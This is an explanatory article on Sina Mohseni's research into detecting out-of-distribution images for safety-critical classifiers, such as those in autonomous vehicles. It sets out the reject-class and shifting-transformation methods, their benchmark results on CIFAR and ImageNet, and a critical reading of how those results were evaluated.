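# Sina Mohseni's research on detecting inputs outside the training distribution

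## Why a vision system needs to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Sina Mohseni is a machine-learning researcher who worked on the safety of neural networks at Texas A&M University and the chip maker NVIDIA. Two of his papers propose ways for an image classifier to detect images unlike its training data. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at the AAAI conference, gave the classifier extra outputs that stand for "none of the known classes". Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead trained on strongly altered copies of the ordinary images; a later version appeared at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) in 2022. Both papers are motivated by safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, but their experiments use standard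 image-classification datasets rather than driving data.

An image classifier maps a picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. A network trained on it will assign one of those ten classes to a photograph of a house number, because it has no other output to give. For each class $k$ the network computes a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

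$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities add up to one over the $K$ known classes, so the network can't assign any to "none of these". The best a ten-class network could do with an unfamiliar image is give each class 10%, but it seldom does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If one logit is 3 higher than nine equal others, its class gets a probability of 69%, and if it is 5 higher, 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the most probable digit received a probability of 91% on average.

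The architecture is a deeper reason why networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. Most image networks at the time used ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a factor $\alpha$ such that the scaled input $\alpha x$ gets a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ for some class. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray $\alpha x$ eventually enters one and stays there as $\alpha$ grows. Each logit then changes at a constant rate in $\alpha$, so the gap between the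 fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, and the softmax probability of its class tends to one. The only condition is that no two classes have the same slopes in a region, which hardly ever fails in a trained network.

However, the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values are bounded. They therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled up noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the results back into the valid pixel range; 99.9% of these images still had a confidence above 95%. The same network gave unaltered photographs of house numbers a mean confidence of 80%, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10 test images. Although 80% is far too high for unfamiliar images, the simplest detectors use this difference in confidence to identify them.

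In 2020, Mohseni and colleagues cited the theorem as a reason to add new outputs to the network rather than recalibrate the old ones. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because a ReLU network with extra "none of these" outputs is still a ReLU network, and far from the data it will still assign near certainty to one output. That output may be one of the new ones, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

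### What the warning is for

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2019), written for engineers, contains Mohseni's fullest account of the safety argument. It starts from two automotive standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO/PAS 21448, or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, including those from inputs outside the training distribution. Both standards suggest monitoring functions that run while the vehicle drives. In ordinary software, such a monitor uses rules to detect problems such as a software crash or a temporary hardware fault. These rules don't help when a classifier runs without faults but returns the wrong class.

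Of four general engineering strategies for safety, Mohseni and colleagues thought the most ambitious, a system that is safe by design, far out of reach for machine learning. They placed outlier detection under "safe fail", which means keeping the vehicle in a safe state when a component goes wrong. Their examples of outliers are unusual or unknown road signs, odd road markings, and rare objects or scenes that the training set lacked or that the network failed to learn, for instance because it had too few examples. (That last case stretches the term, since a rare class in the training data is not from outside the distribution.)

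At run time, the detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. If the score is on the safe side of the threshold, the rest of the system uses the predicted class as usual. Otherwise, the system withholds the class and starts a fallback plan. In the 2019 text, the plan is to warn the driver and hand over control, much as cruise control does when a sensor fails. Hein and colleagues also mention the possibility of using redundant sensors. The 2019 text doesn't cover how much time a driver would need to take over.

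The detector also has to be fast. One established way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it many times with parts switched off at random and measure how much the outputs vary. Mohseni and colleagues cite an implementation for a steering network that needed 128 runs per input, and they wanted a method that a car could run on every frame. This is why the 2020 method and the predecessors of the later methods were meant to add as little as possible to a classifier that is already running.

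*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of some 300 papers, distinguishes outliers from changes in a scene's appearance that leave the correct label the same. Snow, dusk or image compression alters how a stop sign looks, but the classifier should be robust enough to recognise it anyway. An outlier, such as a sign of an unknown type, shares no content with the known classes, so every available label would be wrong. The system needs a detector to identify such inputs and abstain.

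The survey notes that abstaining makes the remaining predictions more reliable but reduces test set coverage, because the system will also reject some ordinary images. It also reports that detection remained much worse on near outliers, which resemble the training data, than on far ones. This matters for the road examples because an unknown road sign looks much like a known one.

### How to measure a detector

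The most common measure of how well a detector separates outliers from ordinary images is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms for every possible threshold. If a higher detection score means "more like an outlier", the AUROC is the percentage of pairs of one outlier and one ordinary image in which the outlier has the higher score. For example, 1,000 outliers and 1,000 test images from the training distribution make a million such pairs. If the outlier has the higher score in 910,000 of them, the AUROC is 91%. Random scores would give 50%.

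AUROC needs no threshold, but a vehicle does. FPR95 measures performance at one strict setting: it is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Unfortunately papers disagree about which group is "positive", and the two readings answer different questions. Here are both for the same imaginary detector:

| | Outliers count as positive | Ordinary images count as positive |
|---|---|---|
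| Threshold set so that the detector | flags 950 of 1,000 outliers | accepts 950 of 1,000 ordinary images |
| Error counted | ordinary images wrongly rejected: 300 | outliers wrongly accepted: 400 |
| FPR95 | 30% | 40% |
| Coverage at this threshold | 70% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Only the threshold and the error counted differ, so an FPR95 from one column is a poor guide to an FPR95 from the other. Mohseni's 2020 paper uses the left-hand convention, in which FPR95 is the share of normal images that trigger false alarms. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

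Coverage, in the last row, is the share of in-distribution images that the system accepts and classifies. In the left-hand column, it equals 100% minus FPR95. At 70% coverage, the car gets no class for three in ten ordinary images, which would be hard to tolerate if the driver had to step in after each rejection.

The proportion of outliers also matters. Mohseni and colleagues tested with equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images, but outliers are much rarer on a road. If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector using the left-hand threshold catches 95 of the 100 outliers in 100,000 images but also rejects 29,970 ordinary images, so about one alarm in 316 is genuine. AUROC and FPR95 do not reflect this because neither depends on how common outliers are.

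### The detectors Mohseni started from

The simplest detector flags an input as a likely outlier when the classifier's highest probability for any class, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline. It needs no retraining, and it works better than the classifier's overconfidence would suggest because outliers only need to score lower than familiar inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes a mean highest probability of 72%, but the AUROC for detecting them was 95%. For a handwritten-digit classifier tested on typeface characters, the AUROC was 85%.

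ODIN sharpens the same signal. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They then shift every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability $S$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

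The shift tends to raise the scores of ordinary images more than those of outliers. In one test, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and cropped ImageNet photographs as the outliers, the share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset, so the detector had separate settings for each kind of outlier it was tested on. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

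The Mahalanobis detector sets the probabilities aside and looks at the network's internal features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the feature vector $f(x)$ from a layer near the output, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class over the training data and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest class:

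$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives distances more weight in directions where the training data vary little. The full version adds a pixel shift like ODIN's and takes a weighted combination of distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 images from each pairing of ordinary data and outliers.

Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors without any real outliers, using ordinary images and copies altered to fool the classifier. In the worst case, a network for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 with house numbers as outliers, the share of outliers caught at 95% coverage fell from 91.9% to 41.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. For ODIN it fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the untuned baseline's 20.3%. The Mahalanobis detector's share also dropped sharply on some other pairings, such as from 90.9% to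 56.6% with the same network and photographs of scenes as outliers. With a network of a different design trained on CIFAR-10, it lost at most 1.2 percentage points. The detectors' dependence on tuning therefore varies, and nobody can tell in advance which case a vehicle will be in. Mohseni's main complaint against both detectors in 2020 was that they relied on samples of the outliers they were supposed to discover.

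Outlier Exposure (OE) avoids it by training on outliers of a different sort. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collected auxiliary outliers, unlabelled pictures from outside the task, and kept them separate from the outliers used for testing. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\,p(x'))\big]$$

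The first part of the loss rewards correct labels on ordinary images. The second is the cross-entropy $H$ between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output for an auxiliary image. It is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The weight $\lambda$, set to 0.5 for images, balances the two parts. For the CIFAR networks, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web. Training with them reduced the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected, averaged over several unseen outlier datasets, from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Some auxiliary images do not help. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Mohseni's 2020 method keeps the auxiliary images but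 changes what the network learns to do with them.

A last group of detectors needs no outliers for training. They use self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data. In the standard example, each training image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network learns to predict the angle. To do this well, it has to learn the shapes and usual orientation of the objects in the training set. Its predictions tend to get worse on unfamiliar objects, and that drop can serve as a detection score. Golan and El-Yaniv's *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018) applied the idea to problems where one class is normal and everything else is an outlier. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, found that self-supervision beat fully supervised methods on difficult near outliers,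 the group on which detectors do worst. Mohseni and colleagues objected in 2020 that the outlier detector in the 2019 paper did not also sort images into classes, and a vehicle needs both the class and the warning.

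## Adding reject classes trained on unlabelled images, 2020

Mohseni's 2020 method uses a single network to classify images and to warn when an input is outside the training distribution. The network has extra outputs, called reject classes, which are trained on auxiliary outliers like those used in Outlier Exposure (OE). Mohseni and colleagues argued that with extra outputs, each with its own decision boundary, the network would learn more about what separates outliers from ordinary images.

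### Training in two steps

The first step is standard supervised training on labelled images of the $K$ known classes, which took 100 passes through the training set for the CIFAR datasets. The second step trains $R$ reject classes, with five for ten known classes and ten for CIFAR-100. The reject classes, which the paper calls an "auxiliary head", are extra nodes in the last layer. They share one softmax with the known classes, so any probability assigned to a reject class lowers the total probability of the known classes.

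In the second step, each batch mixes labelled ordinary images with five times as many auxiliary outliers. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[-\log p_{t(x')}(x')\big], \qquad \lambda = 5.$$

The first term is the loss from step one, and it stops the network from forgetting the known classes. The second trains the network to put an outlier $x'$ into the reject class $t(x')$. Both terms are averages, and the batch holds five outliers per ordinary image, so a weight of 5 on the second term makes each outlier count as much as each ordinary image.

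Nobody has labelled the outliers, so the target $t(x')$ has to be a pseudo-label. The training procedure recomputes it each time an image passes through the network:

$$t(x') = \begin{cases} \arg\max_j p_j(x') & \text{if that output is a reject class,} \\ \text{a reject class drawn at random} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a ten-class network receives a picture of a garden shed early in the second step. The probabilities here are invented:

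| Output | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Automobile | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Other eight known classes together | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reject class 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reject class 2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Reject class 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Reject class 4 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Reject class 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Pseudo-label | random draw: reject class 4 | kept: reject class 4 |
| Detection score | 0.20 | 0.61 |

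On the first pass the top output is "truck", so the rule picks a reject class at random, in this case the fourth. The loss for this image is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Its gradient raises the logit of reject class 4 with a strength of 0.95 and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, so "truck" is lowered the most. On the second pass reject class 4 has the highest output, so the rule keeps it. The loss is down to about 0.87, and further training strengthens the same choice.

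In the CIFAR experiments, Mohseni and colleagues drew auxiliary images without replacement, so a second pass would involve a similar picture, and the network hardly ever saw the same one twice. Each pass through CIFAR's 50,000 training images used 250,000 outliers, so 100 passes use about 25 million, which agrees with the 30% of Tiny Images that they report.

The method is "self-supervised" only in a limited sense. No person labels the auxiliary images, but the training treats an image as an outlier because of the collection it came from. The network chooses only which reject class to assign, and that choice starts as a random draw. In the rotation task of Hendrycks and colleagues, the label is a fact about the image, namely its rotation. Mohseni and colleagues liken their rule to deep clustering, in which an algorithm groups images by similarity and the network learns the groups as labels.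 They suggest replacing the random draws with actual clustering as future work. The loss does not reward the network for using all its reject classes, so in principle most outliers could end up in one.

At run time the network processes each image once. The detection score is the summed probability of the reject classes:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j=K+1}^{K+R} p_j(x)$$

If the score stays below the threshold, the system returns the most probable known class. The abstract's claim of "no extra overheads" is fair for a running system, since a handful of extra outputs add almost no computation. But training takes longer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) reported in *ATOM* that their re-implementation took 14 hours to train, against 5 for OE and 2.5 for a plain classifier.

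### Where the gains over Outlier Exposure arise

Mohseni and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The auxiliary outliers were handwritten letters for MNIST and 80 Million Tiny Images for the rest. For testing they used other datasets: clothing, Japanese characters and typeface characters for MNIST, and five image collections for each of the others. They compared the results with OE and with the maximum-softmax baseline. These are the AUROC figures for the two CIFAR classifiers, in per cent:

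| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, reject classes | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.20 | 99.18 | 82.86 | 95.82 |
| Textures | 96.70 | 99.19 | 84.23 | 89.76 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 95.41 | 97.57 | 82.65 | 89.08 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 96.43 | 98.92 | 79.51 | 88.88 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 92.93 | 93.83 | 77.53 | 77.70 |
| Average | 95.93 | 97.74 | 81.36 | 88.25 |

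The average gain is 1.80 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.89 on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from far outliers. Detection of house numbers rises by almost 13 points, which accounts for more than a third of the gain, while detection of CIFAR-10 images improves by only 0.17. The two CIFAR datasets share no classes but resemble each other closely. For instance, CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. CIFAR-10 images are the near outliers in this test, and the most similar case to an unknown road sign among known ones.

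With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC rises by 0.90 points. But when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, the detector wrongly rejects 30.1% of ordinary images, compared with 26.6% for OE.

OE left little to improve on the two easier tasks. The average gain for SVHN is 0.21 points, and it comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 outliers, both drawn from Tiny Images. The reject classes did slightly worse than OE on textures and scenes. For MNIST, the gain reported in the text is 1.29 points, but the averages in the paper's table, 99.10 for OE and 99.97 for the new method, differ by only 0.87.

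The comparison also depends on how well OE was run. In the original OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported better results with the same network design and five outlier collections, averaging an AUROC of about 96.6 on CIFAR-10 and 83.5 on CIFAR-100. Against those results, the gains shrink to about 1.1 and 4.8 points.

The amount of training may explain part of the remaining difference. Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten passes, using around 1% of Tiny Images. Mohseni and colleagues trained their reject classes for 100 passes, using 30% of the collection. They don't state how long they trained OE. More exposure to outliers helps OE. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected at 95% detection fell from 9.5% to 6.2%. An experiment that gave both losses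 the same images and number of passes would have separated the effect of the reject classes from that of the extra training.

### Mixed outliers

To approximate the mix of outliers a road camera would record, Mohseni and colleagues drew 2,000 images from each of the five collections and tested on them together. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, ODIN's AUROC fell by 14.07 points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 25.84. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the drops were 7.41 and 7.34. The reject-class method, OE and the baseline all lost less than half a point.

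The paper takes the contrast as evidence that the reject classes had learned generalisable features. The reject-class detector's steady score, which is half of that contrast, doesn't support this conclusion. In an equal mixture, one fifth of the pairs that AUROC counts come from each collection, so any detector with fixed settings must score the average of its five separate results, apart from small sampling differences. The baseline, which never saw an outlier in training, also holds steady.

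The drops for ODIN and Mahalanobis show how much these detectors lose when they can't be tuned to one kind of outlier, because a single setting, tuned on 200 images from each collection, had to serve for all five. Mohseni and colleagues found a similar loss when they tuned the detectors on adversarially altered images instead of real outliers. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis lost 13.4 points on average and ODIN 9.87. The experiment is therefore good evidence against tuning on the target outliers, but much weaker evidence on whether reject classes generalise better than OE, which doesn't need such tuning either.

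The advantage over OE shrinks when a single threshold is used for all outliers, which is a harder test. With a separate threshold for each outlier collection, the CIFAR-100 classifier accepts on average 18.5 percentage points more of the ordinary images than OE does. With one threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers in the mixture, Mohseni and colleagues report an advantage of 6.45 points. This is probably because the near outliers now determine the threshold, and the two methods perform almost equally on those. On CIFAR-10 the advantage shrinks less, from 6.5 points to 4.57.

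### Fewer mistakes, at the price of coverage

A detector that rejects some ordinary images may reject the ones the classifier would have misclassified. Mohseni and colleagues measured this by setting the threshold to catch 95% of each outlier collection and counting errors only among the ordinary images that passed. On average, the error rate fell from 4.72% to 2.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.74% to 11.93% on CIFAR-100.

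The paper acknowledges that this comes at the cost of coverage. Its table of false alarms shows how much: at these thresholds the detector rejects on average 10.4% of CIFAR-10 test images and 39.5% of CIFAR-100's. Combining the averages gives a rough count for the 10,000 test images in each dataset:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the detector | 472 | 2,374 |
| Images rejected | 1,040 | 3,950 |
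| Rejected images the classifier would have got wrong | 220 | 1,650 |
| Rejected images the classifier would have got right | 820 | 2,300 |
| Errors that remain | 250 | 720 |

The detector is more likely to reject images that would have been misclassified. On CIFAR-100, these made up about 42% of rejected images, compared with 24% of the whole test set, though most rejected images would have been classified correctly. Rejecting the images with the lowest softmax probability also removes errors, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods on ordinary images alone at equal coverage, so it is unclear whether reject classes are an efficient way to improve accuracy.

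The thresholds also came from the test outliers, which is normal for a benchmark. But a car maker has no sample of the unknown objects its vehicles will meet, so it would have to set the threshold using ordinary images or stand-ins for those objects.

### The role of Tiny Images

In the paper's most revealing experiment, Mohseni and colleagues replaced the auxiliary outliers. Tiny Images is an unusual choice of outliers for CIFAR because CIFAR is a labelled subset of it. They removed the shared images, but the remaining ones come from the same source, have the same resolution, and differ from the training data mainly in content. They call Tiny Images a "mother dataset" and report that its closeness to CIFAR matters for learning features just outside the training distribution.

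They then trained with reduced-size images from ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes, leaving out the 1,000 most commonly used. The average AUROC fell from 97.37 with Tiny Images to 90.40 on CIFAR-10, and from 88.24 to 84.99 on CIFAR-100. (The 97.37 is slightly below the 97.74 in the main table.) The maximum-softmax baseline averages 88.7 on CIFAR-10, and the reject classes improve on it by about nine points with Tiny Images but less than two with ImageNet.

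Blending CIFAR training images into the ImageNet images with a weight of 0.1 raised the results to 91.72 and 85.98. This fits the idea that auxiliary outliers should lie close to the training data, but it recovers less than a fifth of the drop on CIFAR-10. Switching to ImageNet made no difference on SVHN, probably because any photographs are easy to tell from house numbers.

The drop may have occurred because the network learned a shortcut. If reduced ImageNet pictures differ from CIFAR in sharpness or framing, a network can separate the two without learning anything about content, and what it learns won't carry over to new outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned of such easy cues in OE training with text. How the pictures are prepared also seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues used random crops from ImageNet in place of Tiny Images, their re-implementation of the reject-class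 method improved on CIFAR-100, from 91.21 to 96.06.

The similarity between Tiny Images and CIFAR also causes a problem. Many pictures in Tiny Images show trucks, birds and other CIFAR classes but were never included in CIFAR. Chen and colleagues note that some in-distribution images probably remain after the duplicates are removed, though only a small fraction. Training assigns each of them to a reject class, which teaches the network to reject pictures it should recognise.

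Mohseni and colleagues emphasised the size and diversity of the auxiliary set, and sampled without replacement to maximise variety. The earlier OE experiments suggest that diversity matters more than size. Hendrycks and colleagues found that only 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as their usual number, while using CIFAR-10's ten classes as auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline.

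Choosing auxiliary images remains a problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most outlier collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural images. OE also cut the network's accuracy by over ten per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, which a vehicle should recognise rather than reject. For near outliers, *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even a carefully chosen auxiliary collection may miss the fine distinctions that a task requires.

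There is no ready-made equivalent of Tiny Images for road scenes. Mohseni and colleagues suggest gathering unlabelled images while collecting the ordinary training data. The cameras, weather and locations would then match, but the images would be full of the cars, signs and pedestrians that the classifier is supposed to recognise, and someone would have to remove them first.

### Several reject classes or one

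The 2018 OE paper reported that adding one reject class was less competitive than training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for outliers. Mohseni's design uses several reject classes, so their number matters directly to whether the idea explains the results.

Mohseni and colleagues tested 14 values of $R$ from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and eight values from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC averaged 91.1 with a standard deviation of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, and 79.2 with a standard deviation of 5.40 on CIFAR-100. They call the effect on performance "mild and insensitive", which is true of CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the standard deviation is more than three quarters of the 6.89-point gain over OE.

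The averages are also puzzlingly low. With 14 values and a standard deviation of 0.31, no result can lie more than about 1.1 points from the mean. Every CIFAR-10 network in this experiment, including the one with five reject classes, must therefore have scored below 92.3, while the main result for five reject classes is 97.74. These runs must have differed from the main one in some other way, perhaps shorter training, but the paper says only that they all had the same number of epochs. It also says that cross-validation guided the choice of five and ten reject classes, but does not name the outliers used for it.

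A second argument for several reject classes is that they allow better detection scores. Mohseni and colleagues compared six ways of combining the outputs, including the largest reject probability, the sum, and the entropy of the reject probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. On the mixed outliers, the six scores ranged from 97.75 to 97.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 87.72 to 88.44 on CIFAR-100. The sum scored 0.06 points higher than the largest single probability on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 points lower on CIFAR-100. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that several reject classes improve detection compared with one. But all six scores come from networks with several reject classes, and they report no separate result for $R = 1$, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

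## Learning from transformed copies of the training images, 2021 to 2022

Mohseni's second method needs no auxiliary outliers, so it doesn't require an equivalent of Tiny Images for road scenes. The network instead trains on copies of its own training images altered by shifting transformations, which are changes strong enough to move an image away from the original distribution. Mohseni developed the method at NVIDIA with Arash Vahdat and Jay Yadawa, and they released it in June 2021. The conference version, *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2022), appeared at BMVC in November 2022.

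### One encoder and several tasks

Mohseni and colleagues start from a pool of seven transformations. Rotation and translation (shifting the image sideways or up and down) are geometric. The other five are blurring, sharpening, colour jitter (random changes in colour and brightness), Gaussian noise (small random values added to the pixels) and cutout (blanking out a patch).

A shared network, the encoder, turns every image into features, and each task has its own head on top. The main head sorts ordinary images into the known classes, with the usual classification loss $L_{\text{main}}$. The auxiliary heads work on the transformed copies and can learn from two kinds of label. With the self-supervised loss $L_{\text{ssl}}$, a head predicts which transformation produced the copy, for example the angle of a rotation. With $L_{\text{sup}}$, a head predicts the class of the transformed image,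 such as "truck" for a blurred truck, which requires class labels. If $L_n$ is the loss for transformation $n$ and there are $N$ of them, the total is

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_0 L_{\text{main}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n L_n .$$

The weights $\lambda_n$ control how strongly each transformation shapes the shared features. As with earlier rotation-based detectors, the hope is that the heads do worse on unfamiliar objects.

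The detection score measures that failure by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a head spreads its probability. For an image $x$, the score combines the entropy $H$ of the main head's prediction with that of every auxiliary head. In its simplest form this is a sum:

$$s(x) = H\big(p_0(x)\big) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_n(T_n(x))\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

Suppose a rotation head assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to the four possible angles of a familiar truck. The entropy is 0.17. For an unfamiliar object, it might assign 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. The second image gets a higher score even if the main head's confidence is the same for both.

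### Choosing transformations without outliers

The method's closest rival, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), had already shown that the best transformation depends on the data. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to lightly altered copies of one image and different features to other images. CSI also pushes strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, away from the original, as if they were different images. With a single CIFAR-10 class as the normal data, contrastive learning alone had an average AUROC of 87.9. Treating rotated copies as equivalent to the original reduced it to 76.5, and pushing them away raised it to 94.3.

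Rotation does not help with textures, which mostly look the same at any angle. When Tack and colleagues trained on a collection of textures and used textiles as outliers, CSI scored 65.9 with rotation and 80.1 with Gaussian noise, compared with 70.3 for plain contrastive learning. They could predict this without outliers by measuring how well a contrastive network could already separate transformed copies from the originals. The AUROC on the textures was 50.6 for rotation, about chance, and 75.7 for noise.

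Mohseni and colleagues automated the choice in two steps. Bayesian optimisation first picks the set of transformations. It tests some sets by training with them, models how the result depends on the set, and uses that model to decide which set to try next. Seven transformations allow 127 non-empty sets, so this saves many training runs. The researchers had found that gradient-based optimisation did not capture the effect of the transformations themselves.

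Gradients do work for the second step, setting the weights. The weights are adjusted in an outer loop around ordinary training, according to how they change the network that training produces. A single training update with step size $\eta$ is enough to see the principle. The update moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{total}}$, and the effect of a weight on the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ is

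$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial \lambda_n} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla L_n(\theta).$$

The outer loop raises $\lambda_n$ when the two gradients point in similar directions, because learning the transformation task then also reduces the validation loss. It lowers $\lambda_n$ when the gradients conflict.

In both steps, the validation loss is the classification loss on held-out images from the training distribution. The procedure therefore uses no outliers and does not measure how well the network detects them. It assumes that transformations that help the network classify familiar images will also help it detect unfamiliar ones. The evidence from CSI is mixed. With class labels, CSI improved both detection and accuracy, which rose from 93.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Without labels, Tack and colleagues found that CSI's features were much better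 for detection than those of plain contrastive learning, but no better for classification (90.19% accuracy against 90.48%). A selection rule based on classification would therefore not have favored them.

The procedure also requires class labels because it minimises a classification loss. A user with unlabelled data needs a different objective or a set of transformations already chosen on another, labelled dataset. The loss for predicting transformations is a poor substitute because it would favour the easiest transformations to recognise. The separability test from CSI is a better candidate because it needs neither labels nor outliers.

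### A lead that rests on a few test sets

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 (a set of 30 ImageNet classes). Every detector had the same network design. The strongest competing detector was CSI-ens, the ensembled version of CSI, which learns the class and the rotation angle together, processes four rotated copies of each test image, and averages their logits.

*SSD*, another rival method, by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), learns features by self-supervision and then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the training data. In its general form, it groups the training features into clusters and uses the distance to the nearest one, so it can work without class labels. An extension uses labels where they exist.

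Mohseni and colleagues report these average AUROCs, in per cent:

| Training data | Plain classifier | SSD | CSI-ens | Transformations, $L_{\text{ssl}}$ only | Transformations, $L_{\text{ssl}}+L_{\text{sup}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.98 | 92.45 | 94.37 | 95.42 | 95.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.84 | 76.35 | 79.98 | 80.78 | 84.35 |
| ImageNet-30 | 87.01 | 94.14 | 95.67 | 92.08 | 96.69 |

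With both losses, the transformation method has the best average on all three datasets. The largest lead over CSI-ens is 4.37 points on CIFAR-100, but the results for the separate outlier collections are very uneven:

| Outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier | CSI-ens | $L_{\text{ssl}}$ only | $L_{\text{ssl}}+L_{\text{sup}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.38 | 87.11 | 90.64 |
| Textures | 78.31 | 85.47 | 77.99 |
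| Scenes (Places365) | 78.10 | 77.87 | 92.62 |
| ImageNet | 82.41 | 80.66 | 79.25 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 75.22 | 74.32 | 74.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.44 | 79.25 | 91.56 |

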